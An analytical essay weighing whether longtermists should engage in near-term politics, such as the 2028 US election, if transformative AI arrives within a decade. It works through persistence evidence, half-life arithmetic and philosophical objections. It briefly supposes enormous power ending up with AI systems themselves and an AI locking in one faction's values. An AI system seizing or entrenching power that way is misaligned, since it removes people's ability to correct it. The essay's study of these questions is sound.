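# The longtermist case for taking part in near-term politics if transformative AI arrives within a decade

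## What longtermism asks of politics, and the argument in outline

Longtermism is the view that a key moral priority of our time is to influence the long-term future for the better. Longtermists disagree about how much everyday politics matters to that future. Many would say that the result of a 2028 national election hardly matters for the year 3000, because political gains and losses reverse, fade or cancel out over a few generations. Others argue that AI may transform society within about ten years, and that the governments, institutions and habits of public debate in place then could shape what follows for a very long time.

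The definition comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, who gave it in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that he co-founded. He distinguished it from strong longtermism, which holds that the long-term future is the most important priority, not just one of several. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the strong view and defines the far future as everything from roughly 100 years after a decision onwards. The argument about politics needs only the weaker view. MacAskill thinks the difference matters little in practice, because by his guess society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding the long-term future, and he would be very happy with 1%.

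Both views depend on the number of people who may yet live. In the most restricted scenario that Greaves and MacAskill consider, humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. About 100 trillion people (10¹⁴) would then be still to come, and lowering the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a million lives.

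This arithmetic applies to politics only if political effects last. Greaves and MacAskill take seriously the possibility that the expected differences between actions shrink quickly with time, which they call the washing-out hypothesis, and they accept it for some decisions. To find exceptions, they look for persistent states, which are conditions the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. If the world could settle into one of several such states that differ in value, and an action taken now changes the odds of each, then the action's effect does not wash out. Human extinction is their clearest example of a persistent state, but a change of governing party is not obviously one.

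### Significance, persistence and contingency

In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares events by three factors. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that duration which would not have come about without the event. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, make this exact. Let T be how long the state lasts given the event, ΔT the extra time that it lasts because of the event, and ΔV the value that the event adds. Then:

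- significance = ΔV / ΔT
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplied together, the three give ΔV. A low score on any one of them can therefore cancel high scores on the others.

MacAskill's main political example is the abolition of slavery. He rates its significance as very high, ranking it among the most important moral changes in history. Its persistence can only be forecast, since most of the legal bans date from the nineteenth century and nobody knows how long they will hold. The dispute is over its contingency. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that historians have largely given up the idea that economics made abolition inevitable. He pointed to the Netherlands, in some sense the first modern economy, where petitions against slavery gathered almost no signatures. He thinks even odds are a reasonable guess for whether a world with today's technology would have banned slavery. Plant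 (2023), reviewing the book in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, finds this hard to believe. Campaigners for the rights of women, gay people and animals tended to reach the same ideas at around the same time, so Plant measures the contingency of such movements in decades, and allows 300 years for abolition only to be generous.

These two guesses lead to very different estimates of what the campaign achieved. Suppose, for illustration, that abolition will last a million years. If the early abolitionists brought it forward by 300 years, its contingency is 300 / 1,000,000, or 0.0003, and their campaign gained 300 years of freedom. If there was an even chance that slavery would otherwise have lasted the whole million years, the contingency is 0.5 and the expected gain is 500,000 years. The second gain is more than 1,600 times the first, with significance and persistence unchanged.

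*On What we Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, makes a different complaint, that MacAskill credits moral persuaders with ending slavery and neglects Toussaint Louverture, John Brown and Abraham Lincoln. If revolt, war and legislation did much to end slavery, then abolition is stronger evidence for the long-run importance of political contests than MacAskill's account suggests.

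An ordinary presidential election scores differently. Its significance may be large, but its persistence is usually low, because a term lasts four years and a successor can undo much of what a president did by order. Its contingency depends on whether the same policies would have arrived under the rival candidate, or four years later. This is easy to misjudge because close results are so striking. *The US presidential election is tractable, very important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from before the 2024 vote, notes that 42,918 votes across three swing states decided the 2020 election, and 537 votes in Florida decided the one in 2000. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) predicts that a few hundred thousand votes in a handful of states will settle the next one. Such margins suggest that a modest push could change who wins, but they don't show whether the same policies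 would have come anyway. An election in 2028 could matter for the year 3000 only if something made its effects far more persistent than usual, and the longtermist argument is that AI could do this.

### The transition, and the battles before it

Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The transition is the period in which people develop transformative AI and it takes effect. Many writers instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly a system that can do the wide range of tasks that people can do. AGI is defined by its abilities and transformative AI by its effects, so the two may not arrive at the same time. MacAskill links them through research. He told 80,000 Hours that if AI systems take over research and development, the equivalent of thousands of years of technological progress might happen within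 a lifetime, and enormous power might end up with one company, one country or the AI systems themselves.

A near-term political battle is a contest over office, law, institutions or norms of public debate that will be decided within about ten years. Elections are the most visible kind, and the 2028 US presidential race attracts the most attention among people worried about AI. Richardson (2025), in *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics*, calls either that election or the 2024 one "probably the most important election in human history". Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, emphasizes the primaries. He expects general-election candidates to adopt cautious language about AI by default, so he thinks the real choice comes earlier, when both parties' nominations are open. It is uncertain how much voters will care. McGuire, in *The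 Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the race, although it played no part in 2024. A commenter under Herd's post cites polls in which a third of voters put the economy first and AI does not register.

Disputes over constitutional limits are about what office-holders may do, whoever they are. Herd's hopes depend on a president who can slow AI development without waiting for Congress. Someone who fears concentrated power will see that freedom as dangerous, and Herd grants that the worry is valid.

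Laws on AI bind developers directly. Another commenter under Herd's post says that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, the following year. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

The remaining kind, conflict over speech and culture, is not settled by an election, and the participants often cannot say who won. *AI Politics, Polarization, and Chaos*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI will become part of the culture war and that opponents will try to discredit researchers by digging up their old internet comments.

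The ways of taking part in any of these differ a good deal in the time and money they require. Voting takes an hour or so and adds one vote to the total. Donating and campaigning take more, may move many votes, and often tie a person (and perhaps a cause) to one side. Non-partisan policy work means drafting rules and explaining them to officials of any party. One of Herd's commenters prefers it because a candidate who raises AI safety in a speech will use it to score points and so turn it into a party issue. Institutional reform changes the rules for later contests, such as how courts, legislatures or elections work. An argument for one of these activities may give little support to the others. For instance, *Draft Moskovitz* urges the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz to run for president, and claims that even a losing campaign would bring AI safety to national attention. This supports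 campaigning but hardly shows that a single vote matters.

### The six premises

The case for taking part, on longtermist grounds, needs six claims:

1. Transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving within ten years.
2. The transition would fix some features of society for a very long time.
3. What the transition fixes depends partly on political and epistemic conditions at that time.
4. Those conditions depend partly on battles that people fight now.
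5. People can tell well enough which outcomes of those battles are better.
6. Extra effort changes the outcomes at a cost that compares well with other uses of the same time and money.

A society's epistemic conditions are how well it can find out what is true, say it openly and correct its mistakes. The event in premise 2 is usually called lock-in. After it, far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for the feature in question.

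If all six premises hold, a longtermist has good reason to put some additional effort into some near-term political battles ahead of at least some alternatives. This does not show that politics is the best longtermist cause or which party to support. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney draw a related distinction within longtermism, between the minimal form that the standard arguments establish and a more expansive form that would require much more in practice. Similarly, the six premises could justify a few well-chosen political projects without justifying a general shift to politics.

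The premises vary in strength, and their weaknesses compound. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all six together would have a chance of about 26%. A longtermist may still act on a one-in-four chance when the stakes are large enough, but confidence in each premise can hide considerable doubt about the whole argument.

If premise 1 is false, a victory in 2028 could be undone in the decades before the transition begins. If premise 2 is false, later generations can correct whatever the transition got wrong, so the battle matters for decades rather than millennia. This part of the argument has drawn strong criticism. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), also on Crooked Timber, calls MacAskill's picture of history as molten glass, malleable at present and likely to set, contentious. Plant suspects special pleading, since people have always thought their own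 time special, and notes that MacAskill himself has argued elsewhere against the idea that the present is pivotal. Even if a lasting settlement is coming, premises 3 and 4 could fail. Engineering or competition between firms might determine its content, or political conditions might follow from slow changes in wealth and education that no campaign can shift.

A failure of premise 5 is worse, because we then wouldn't know whether taking part does good or harm, let alone how much. MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours the example of John Stuart Mill and other early utilitarians, who wanted Britain to keep coal in the ground for the sake of posterity. They badly underestimated the reserves, and MacAskill thinks that acting on their view would probably have done harm. Writers on present-day politics disagree about how easy it is to tell whom to support. *Politics is an EA blindspot* treats the answer as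 obvious and calls on the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, to stop Donald Trump. Herd would support a candidate of either party who takes the risks of AI seriously. His commenters, going through the likely candidates, found that politicians' policies on AI don't always match how important they expect it to be. They describe Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, as proposing a moratorium on data centres while calling AI a bubble, and JD Vance, a Republican, as expecting AI to be a very big deal while dismissing concerns about its safety.

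Premise 6 compares political work with rival uses of the same resources, and political work can lose that comparison even if the first five premises are true. MacAskill and colleagues split the value of extra work on a problem into the value of making progress and the amount of progress that the extra work produces. The first five premises concern the value of progress, which may be high for a close, important election. Each unit of extra work may still produce little progress, because so many people already put money and time into the election. The rival uses are also strong, at least by longtermist estimates. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety and policy would lower existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, by at least 0.001 percentage points. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the figure,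 but a donor choosing between a campaign and a research group has to make some comparison of this kind.

People also have ordinary reasons for political action, such as wages, schools, war or civil rights. The longtermist argument does not depend on these reasons, and they hold whether or not its six premises are true. Plant's objection to longtermism itself is that people already had reason to care about advanced AI, pandemics, war and liberal values, so it is unclear what the long view changes. MacAskill replied, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, that it would be surprising and suspicious if the best thing to do for the very long term were also the best thing to do for the short term. By the same reasoning, a longtermist who concludes that the far future requires a victory for the party he or she already supported has reason to recheck premise 5.

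## The objection that political swings average out

According to the averaging-out objection, an election in 2028 hardly matters for the year 3000. People who raise it often treat four separate claims as one, though each needs its own evidence.

- Swings reverse. A party's win provokes a correction: voters turn against the winner and the next government undoes its work. We would expect opinion to move regularly against whoever governs, and narrowly won reforms to disappear soon afterwards.
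- Effects fade. Nobody sets out to undo the change, but later laws, wars and inventions overwrite it. Places that once chose differently should then grow steadily more alike.
- Independent swings cancel. Each side wins about as often as the other, so the long-run average hardly moves. This requires a long record in which one result does not help to predict the next.
- Long-term trends reassert themselves. Wealth, technology or education determines where a society ends up, and politics only changes the date. Places that rejected a reform should then adopt it later anyway, as Plant expects they would have done with abolition.

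A reform can escape some of these and not others: a law that nobody ever repeals may still score low on contingency.

### The arithmetic of cancelling and fading

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two parties governs in each four-year term, and a term scores +1 if party A governs and −1 if party B does. The average score over n terms has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.2 over 25 terms (a century) and 0.02 over 2,500 terms (10,000 years). An average one standard deviation above zero means party A governs 60% of the time over the century, but only 51% over the 10,000 years.

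This calculation describes the average across terms, not the value of a single victory. Winning one term turns a −1 into a +1 regardless of the other tosses, and four years of better government are worth the same whether 25 terms follow or 2,500. If the tosses are independent, the benefit of a victory is limited to its own term. If the party in office instead has a 75% chance of keeping it at each election, a victory also improves the party's odds in later terms, by less each time, and the total benefit is worth two terms instead of one.

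The half-life of a political change is the time it takes for half of the difference made by the outcome to disappear. If the effects fade steadily with a half-life of h years, they add up to h / ln 2 years at full strength, or about 1.44 times the half-life, however long the future lasts. A change with a six-year half-life therefore adds up to about 8.7 years at full strength.

| Half-life | Total, in full-strength years | Left after 100 years | Left after 1,000 years |
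|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 8.7 | 0.001% | practically nothing |
| 50 years | 72 | 25% | 0.0001% |
| 500 years | 721 | 87% | 25% |
| 5,000 years | 7,213 | 99% | 87% |

The sums assume that no event permanently fixes the outcome while part of the effect remains. If no such event occurs, the dispute is about which row describes real politics.

### Do swings reverse?

The best-known account of reversal is the thermostatic model of public opinion, which the political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka developed. In this model, P* is the amount of a policy that the public wants and P is the amount it gets. When pollsters ask people whether they want more or less, the answers track the difference, R = P* − P. If the government raises P, R falls even though P* hasn't changed. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and social spending, and he and Soroka later found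 it in Britain and Canada.

The model implies less reversal than people often suppose, because an increase is fully reversed only if spending was already where the public wanted it. Say the public wants spending of 100, the state spends 90, and a new government raises it to 105. Voters who wanted 10 more now want 5 less. A government that responds to them will cut only 5, which leaves two-thirds of the increase in place.

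Close elections allow a more direct test. Luck largely decides a race won by a handful of votes, so districts that narrowly elected a Republican should otherwise resemble those that narrowly elected a Democrat. Researchers can then treat later differences between the two groups as effects of the result, a method called regression discontinuity. *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* applies it to Congress and the US state legislatures. Electing the Republican raised the probability of a conservative roll-call vote by about 40 percentage points. The party that narrowly won was still more likely than not to hold the seat a decade later, and in the Senate and the lower chambers of state legislatures this remained true after three decades.

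That is hard to reconcile with the idea that swings reverse quickly, or that each election is an independent coin toss, but it concerns single seats. A party can hold a seat for thirty years and still lose its majority several times, and a US president's party usually loses seats in the midterm elections.

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, applied the same method to laws (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *Persistence in policy*, 2023). He traced more than 800 state policies put to close referendums in the US since 1900, and compared measures that passed with measures that failed, within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the measures that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly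 failed.

These two percentages also suggest roughly how the gap narrowed. Right after the vote, nearly all the winners and hardly any of the losers were presumably in force, so the gap started close to 100 points. Over the century, repeal of winners narrowed it by about 20 points and later passage of losers by nearly 40, which fits the claim about trends better than the claim about reversal.

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that towns also tend to try again after local land conservation measures fail. Towns where a measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than towns where one barely passed, and second attempts succeeded about half the time.

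Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years. Because most of the loss comes in the early decades, he thinks a narrow win probably adds at least 100 years to the time a policy spends in force. Organisations that estimate the value of policy campaigns have typically assumed about five years. He thinks policies last because politicians and voters stop thinking about the issue once the vote is over. Left-wing and right-wing measures lasted about equally well, as did important and unimportant ones. But measures that attracted more news coverage lasted less well, so AI policy settled in the middle of a presidential race may not last as long. These figures are likely to overstate how long a policy's effects last, because a policy may stay in force after it has stopped mattering.

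### From decades to millennia

Evidence on spans of more than a century comes from persistence studies in economics, which relate conditions in a place today to events there long ago. Among the best known is Melissa Dell's study of Peru. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish colonial government made more than 200 indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts on either side of the boundary of this forced-labour system, the mita, and estimated that it still lowered household consumption by around 25% nearly two centuries after it ended.

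Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, doubts that much of this literature can support its conclusions. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so 250 towns are not 250 independent pieces of evidence. Many variables also change gradually from north to south or from coast to interior, and any two that follow the same pattern will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly demonstrated the problem by regressing one set of spatial noise on another, which gave hugely inflated t-statistics. (A t-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, and researchers usually treat a value of about 2 or more as significant.) In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly then applied simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals, and the effects typically fell by more than half.

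Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, went further. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" value, generated separately so that any link between the two was due to chance. With no correction for geography, 38% of the simulations gave a t-statistic above 2, and 8% gave one above 4. They then re-ran a leading regression from each of 30 persistence studies, controlling for geographical trends and the similarity of neighbours. Only two effects remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level, although most of the original papers had reported p-values of about 0.001 or less.

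Conley and Kelly say they are not trying to disprove any single study, and that an insignificant result does not show that an effect is absent. They conclude only that the data cannot settle whether the legacies of history are overwhelming or trivial. Objectors therefore cannot cite them as proof that institutions fade, and longtermists cannot rely on the original studies.

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, also cites studies of recovery from American bombing in Japan and Vietnam. Economists found that, half a century later, the most and least heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. These cases support the claim about trends, but they may be a poor guide to politics. A bombed city's harbour, roads and surviving inhabitants draw people back, while there may be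 nothing comparable to get a law passed after it has failed by a few hundred votes.

The referendum results are strong evidence against quick reversal, but they cannot show persistence over millennia. Most of the records come from the United States, which is only 250 years old. Suppose the 40-point gap left after a century then has a half-life of 1,000 years. It would shrink to about 37 points over the following century, a change probably too small to detect in 800 referendums. After 10,000 years, 0.04 of a point would remain. A century of records therefore looks almost the same whether a difference is permanent or will disappear long before the far future.

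### Tarsney's nullifying events

Since no data reach that far, philosophers have asked what would have to be true for an effect to matter anyway. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which he values at 10,000 years of healthy life. The other tries to put the world into some better state, S, in the hope that it will stay there. The value of the attempt depends on how much better S is than the alternative, how much the money raises the chance of S, how persistent S is, and how persistent the alternative is. Campaigners easily forget the alternative's persistence, but in Freitas-Groff's data the gap between narrow winners and narrow losers shrank mostly because the losing policies were later adopted.

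Tarsney models failures of persistence as "exogenous nullifying events". Such an event puts the world into S, or takes it out of S, regardless of its previous state, so the original intervention no longer makes a difference. "Exogenous" means that the choice between the two ways of spending does not affect the event's probability. In his main example, S is the existence of an intelligent civilisation. The effect of saving humanity now would be nullified by a later catastrophe, or by the evolution of another intelligent species that took humanity's place. For a law, the equivalent events are repeal and late adoption.

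The key parameter is r, the expected number of nullifying events per year. The chance that none has occurred by time t is e^(−rt), which is steady fading again, with a half-life of ln 2 / r. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the expected value of the attempt is

EV = p · v · ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the money raises the probability of S, v is the extra value per year of being in S, and T is 500 million years, when the Earth may become uninhabitable. Unless r is tiny, the result is close to pv / r. Time is counted from 1,000 years from now, where Tarsney draws the line between the near and the far future.

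He deliberately chooses numbers that are unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that the $1 million raises the probability of survival by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and that civilisation produces 6 billion years of healthy life per year, roughly as it does now. Spending on the far future then does more good than spending on public health only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per year, a half-life of about 58 million years. If people settle other star systems, the value at stake grows with the volume of space they occupy, and the threshold rises to 0.000135, a half-life of about 5,100 years. If the money instead raises the probability of survival by 10⁻¹⁰ and civilisation produces a hundred times as much value per year, r need only be below about 0.006 even without space travel, a half-life of about 115 years.

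Freitas-Groff's half-life of 50 years corresponds to an r of about 0.014, which is above all three thresholds. The comparison is rough because p and v would be different for a law. But a political victory in 2028 would also have to survive the 1,000 years before Tarsney's calculation starts, and a 50-year half-life would shrink the difference it makes about a millionfold over that period. Tarsney expects r to be significantly higher for reforms of institutions and values than for extinction, since later generations can fairly easily undo such reforms, or achieve them after an early failure.

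Tarsney doesn't think that the objection defeats longtermism in general. Nobody knows what r is, and if there is even a small chance that it is very low, that chance accounts for most of the expected value. Suppose we assign a one-in-a-thousand chance to space settlement and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is 10⁻⁶ or less. Those chances alone make the far-future option worth at least 47 times as much as public health. He is uneasy about this because the conclusion depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

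One could defend almost any election campaign in the same way, by citing a remote chance that its result will last a million years. The argument is weak without an explanation of how the result would last. Tarsney mentions one possibility, that some institutions or values are prone to lock-in. MacAskill answers the objection by saying that AI could cause such lock-in.

### Thorstad on how few decisions qualify

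Thorstad accepts that some acts have large, predictable effects on the far future, but argues that they are rare. He gives three reasons to think that the best available option seldom has expected long-run benefits that exceed the expected short-run effects of every alternative.

Thorstad calls one of them rapid diminution, meaning that very large long-run effects are usually so improbable that they add little to the expected value. If an act's long-run effect follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than fifty is less than one in a million, and the chance that it saves billions is negligible. Thorstad does not claim that the bell curve is always the right model. His evidence that real effects follow this pattern is mostly the bombing studies and the weakness of the persistence literature, so the limits of both apply to this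 part of his argument.

Another reason is what Thorstad calls "washing out", where an act's possible good and bad effects cancel when we estimate its value in advance. For example, a careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent. Greaves and MacAskill use the same phrase for effects that shrink with time. The coin-toss argument is different again, because it concerns wins and losses that actually happen one after another. Thorstad's version allows that a single election could change everything, in a direction we cannot predict.

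He makes this precise with a model from economics. Before seeing any evidence, treat an act's long-run value as equally likely to be good or bad, with variance σ²ᵤ. Then someone produces a forecast, s, whose error has variance σ²ₑ. The best estimate of the act's value is not s but D × s, where

D = 1 / (1 + σ²ₑ / σ²ᵤ)

If the error variance is 99 times the prior variance, D is 0.01, and a forecast benefit of 100 lives should count as one. Thorstad thinks long-range forecasts of value are noisy in this way, though he does not estimate how noisy. Few studies test predictions even 20 to 30 years ahead, and he knows of none that test predictions over centuries outside narrow scientific fields. Historians still cannot easily say whether the Roman destruction of Carthage was good or bad for us. He also gives the recent example of longtermists lobbying for limits on US exports of computing chips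 to China, which may have worsened relations between the two countries.

How much this matters for a particular contest depends on how much we know about it. People also disagree about whether anyone can identify the better side. A forecast that a law will reduce lead poisoning is more accurate than a forecast of the law's effects in the fourth millennium. Anyone who relies on such a long-range forecast should expect to discount it heavily.

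The remaining reason is that people do not know about most of the things they could do. The result of some county election may alter the next thousand years, but a donor with $5,000 chooses among the campaigns she has heard of, and that election is probably not one of them. So a few possible political acts may have enormous effects even if no familiar campaign is a good bet.

Thorstad concludes that longtermists have to show, case by case, that these problems are absent. This is a reasonable demand to make of political projects, but it does not rule them out. Because narrowly passed laws are durable, we should be somewhat less sceptical about persistence than the bombing studies alone would suggest.

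### Why extinction is different

Even people who press the objection usually make an exception for human extinction, because the four claims at the start barely apply to it. No later election can reverse extinction, no survivors remain to overwrite it or resume the old trend, and a lucky century can't cancel an unlucky one that ends in it. Tarsney allows for a replacement, such as another intelligent species, but he assumes one would appear no more often than once in a million years. That rate alone would give the effect of extinction a half-life of almost 700,000 years.

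Thorstad's example is the Space Guard Survey, which the US Congress began funding in the 1990s to track dangerous asteroids. For $70 million, it mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Astronomers can predict orbits far ahead and estimate the damage of an impact, so the evidence is much better than for most long-range forecasts. The value of preventing an impact is also simpler to judge, because it depends only on whether it would be good for humanity to continue, and many philosophers are cautiously optimistic that it would.

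But his price for this protection looks wrong. He assumes one large impact every 6,000 centuries, a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact causes extinction, and at least 10¹³ future lives, and arrives at about $7 per life saved. For a survey that protects one century, those inputs give about $42,000. One gets $7 only by leaving out the one-in-6,000 chance of an impact. With the 10¹⁴ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted scenario, the cost is about $4,200, close to the several thousand dollars that Thorstad cites for saving a life today. Larger estimates of the future population still favour the survey by a wide margin. The correction weakens his claim that the survey is a bargain even on cautious assumptions, but not the point about persistence.

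The exception has limits. Averting one catastrophe gains little if another soon follows. At a constant extinction risk of 1% a year, humanity could expect to survive only about 100 more years. Thorstad is also reluctant to extend the exception to AI and engineered pandemics, where the evidence is thinner and attempts to help can backfire. He mentions that effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful, and later lost their seats on its board.

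Still, the exception matters for politics. A safety law that the next government repeals after four years would normally be a short-lived victory, but the repeal would not undo the law's effect if it had prevented an extinction that would otherwise have happened in those four years.

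## How an early arrival date changes the calculation

In October 2019 the computer scientist Wei Dai argued online about whether political upheavals matter in the long run. His father had lived through China's Cultural Revolution and used to warn him to watch for the next one. Dai had thought it crazy to worry about this in the West, but events at American universities changed his mind. He suspected that people compete to display whichever virtues their society currently prizes, and that past some threshold the competition becomes self-reinforcing. Nobody can predict which virtues it will favour.

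The other person in the argument trusted long-term trends. They argued that societies have tended to turn against slavery and torture as they grew richer, and that a few years of campus politics are too short a period to judge such a trend by. They added that right-wing radio hosts had been making much the same complaints about universities for decades. Dai objected that Russia and China adopted communism while they were extremely poor, and the other person replied that a few exceptions don't refute a general trend. Dai then asked whether this meant that another cultural revolution could happen but would be temporary, after which the long-term trends would resume. The other person said that was pretty fair, which makes their position a version of the averaging-out objection.

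Some longtermists hope for a Long Reflection, a period of centuries or more in which humanity could build very powerful AI but waits until it has a better idea of what to aim for. Dai replied that he feared a society undergoing a cultural revolution would abandon this delay, build a superintelligent AI as soon as possible and lock in its own values, even at greater risk. The revolutionary fervour might die down twenty years later, but by then the AI would already be acting on those values. The other person agreed this was plausible and important, but doubted that anyone would ever attempt a Long Reflection. Dai doubted it too, but thought it was worth pushing for.

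Dai's scenario requires only that conditions at one moment count for far more than conditions at other times, so it does not depend on AI coming soon. An early date also matters because people can still affect conditions at a moment that is a few years away.

### One moment instead of the average

If every year's politics contributed equally to the value of the future, the long-run average would be the right quantity to look at. It is the wrong quantity if the future depends on politics in one particular year. In the coin-toss example, each party governs for close to half of the 10,000 years. But only one of them governs when the transition comes, and if that party settles how people use AI from then on, the other 2,499 terms hardly matter. (Whether a transition would really settle anything for so long is premise 2. For the moment, suppose that it would.)

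The average is still useful as a forecast for the distant future. It gives each party a 50% chance of governing in 2400, and no campaign today can do much to change that. A campaign can do more to change who governs in the near future. Suppose again that the party in office has a 75% chance of keeping it at each election. A party that wins in 2028 then has a 75% chance of being in office after the 2032 election, and a party that loses has a 25% chance. This 50-point gap halves at each later election, to 25 points after 2036 and less than one point after 2056. The 2028 result could therefore matter a great deal for a transition in 2031 and hardly at all for one in 2060.

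Dai's scenario also suggests that the arrival date may depend on political conditions. Suppose that upheavals always pass and take up only 10% of history, but that a society in the middle of one is five times as likely in any given year to rush into building powerful AI. The chance that the transition falls within an upheaval would still be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%.

### How much of a victory is left

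A political change with a half-life of H years keeps a share of 2^(−t/H) of its original strength after t years. With a half-life of six years, far below Freitas-Groff's 50 years for laws, 71% of the change is left if the transition arrives in 3 years, 31% if it arrives in 10 years, 3% in 30 years and about 0.001% in 100 years.

Nobody knows the date, however. The simplest way to allow for this is to give the transition a constant chance h of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. Let λ be the rate at which the political change fades, so that λ = ln 2 / H. The probability that the transition arrives around time t is proportional to h·e^(−ht), and the share of the change left at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all future times gives

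expected share = ∫₀^∞ h e^(−ht) e^(−λt) dt = h / (h + λ)

If the change disappeared all at once, with a constant yearly chance λ, and the transition had a constant yearly chance h, the probability that the transition came first would be h / (h + λ). If the transition's median date is m years away, then h = ln 2 / m, and the expected share is H / (H + m), where H = ln 2 / λ is the change's half-life.

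| Years to the transition | Share left if the date is certain | Expected share if this is only the median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 67% |
| 5 | 56% | 55% |
| 10 | 31% | 38% |
| 30 | 3% | 17% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 6% |

The two columns are similar for near dates and very different for distant ones. When the median arrival date is 100 years away, uncertainty about the date raises the expected share almost 6,000-fold, because these assumptions still leave a 13% chance of arrival within the first 20 years. Those early arrivals account for 91% of the expected share.

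The expected share of the change that remains at the transition depends mostly on the chance of an early arrival, so two people with the same median can reach quite different conclusions. Suppose one forecaster is certain that the transition is 25 years away, which leaves 5.6% of the change. Another gives a 20% chance to 3 years and an 80% chance to 25 years. Her median is also 25 years, but her expected share is 18.6%, more than three times as high, and three-quarters of it comes from the 3-year case.

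Assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival probably exaggerates this effect when the median is far away, because it makes arrival as likely next year as in any other year. If some unsolved problem rules out arrival for the first five years, and the constant chance starts only then, every figure in the right-hand column falls to 56% of its value. For a date 50 or 100 years away, the reduced figures are still far higher than those in the middle column.

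The date also matters much less for changes that last. If a change has a half-life of 50 years, 96% of it is left after 3 years and 25% after a century, a ratio of about four. With a half-life of six years, the ratio is more than 70,000. An early transition therefore strengthens the case for fighting over things that usually fade quickly, such as who holds office, much more than the case for fighting over durable laws.

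### Whether to wait for a later battle

If we knew that the transition was exactly ten years away, it would be better to save the money for later than to spend it on winning now. A victory today would have 31% of its strength left by then, while a similar victory nine years from now would have 89%.

With a constant yearly chance and a median of ten years, the advice is the opposite. The chance that the transition is still to come in nine years is only 54%, so a battle then has an expected share of about 20%, compared with 38% for the same battle today. On this assumption, waiting never brings the transition closer and always adds some risk of missing it. Real forecasts lie between these extremes. Most people who work on the question think the next few years carry some risk, but also expect warning signs before the transition.

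An essay on the blog Multiplier suggests dropping the single date. It argues that the important decisions about AI will be spread over years, some before the technical milestones and some after, and groups them into four-year periods that roughly match US presidential terms. It gives the example of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who places about 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. On those numbers, the president who takes office in January 2029 would preside over a quarter of what matters. That is a large share for one election, but the winners in 2032 and afterwards would together preside over about 60%.

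A change that takes effect in January 2029 and has a six-year half-life keeps, on average, 80% of its strength during the first term and 50% during the next. Under Greenblatt's weights, it would have about 30% of its full effect on decisions up to 2036, plus at most another 16% on later ones. The argument for early battles therefore still holds if we replace the single decisive moment with an extended period, provided that much of that period falls in the next decade.

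The essay then adjusts for leverage, meaning how much difference a person's work makes if events follow a given schedule. It gives work for the period before 2029 triple weight and work for the period after 2036 one-third weight, because few people are working on AI risk now and we know which companies and leaders matter. Greenblatt's four figures become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The essay says the multipliers may be totally wrong, since they come from a 2024 survey on a slightly different question. The adjustment greatly raises the share for the period before anyone elected in 2028 takes office but hardly changes the share for the 2029–2032 term.

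### What forecasters expect in late 2026

Forecasters who appear to disagree about a date are often forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, tracks several milestones. The main milestone in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), came in August and gave slightly earlier dates with somewhat more confidence.

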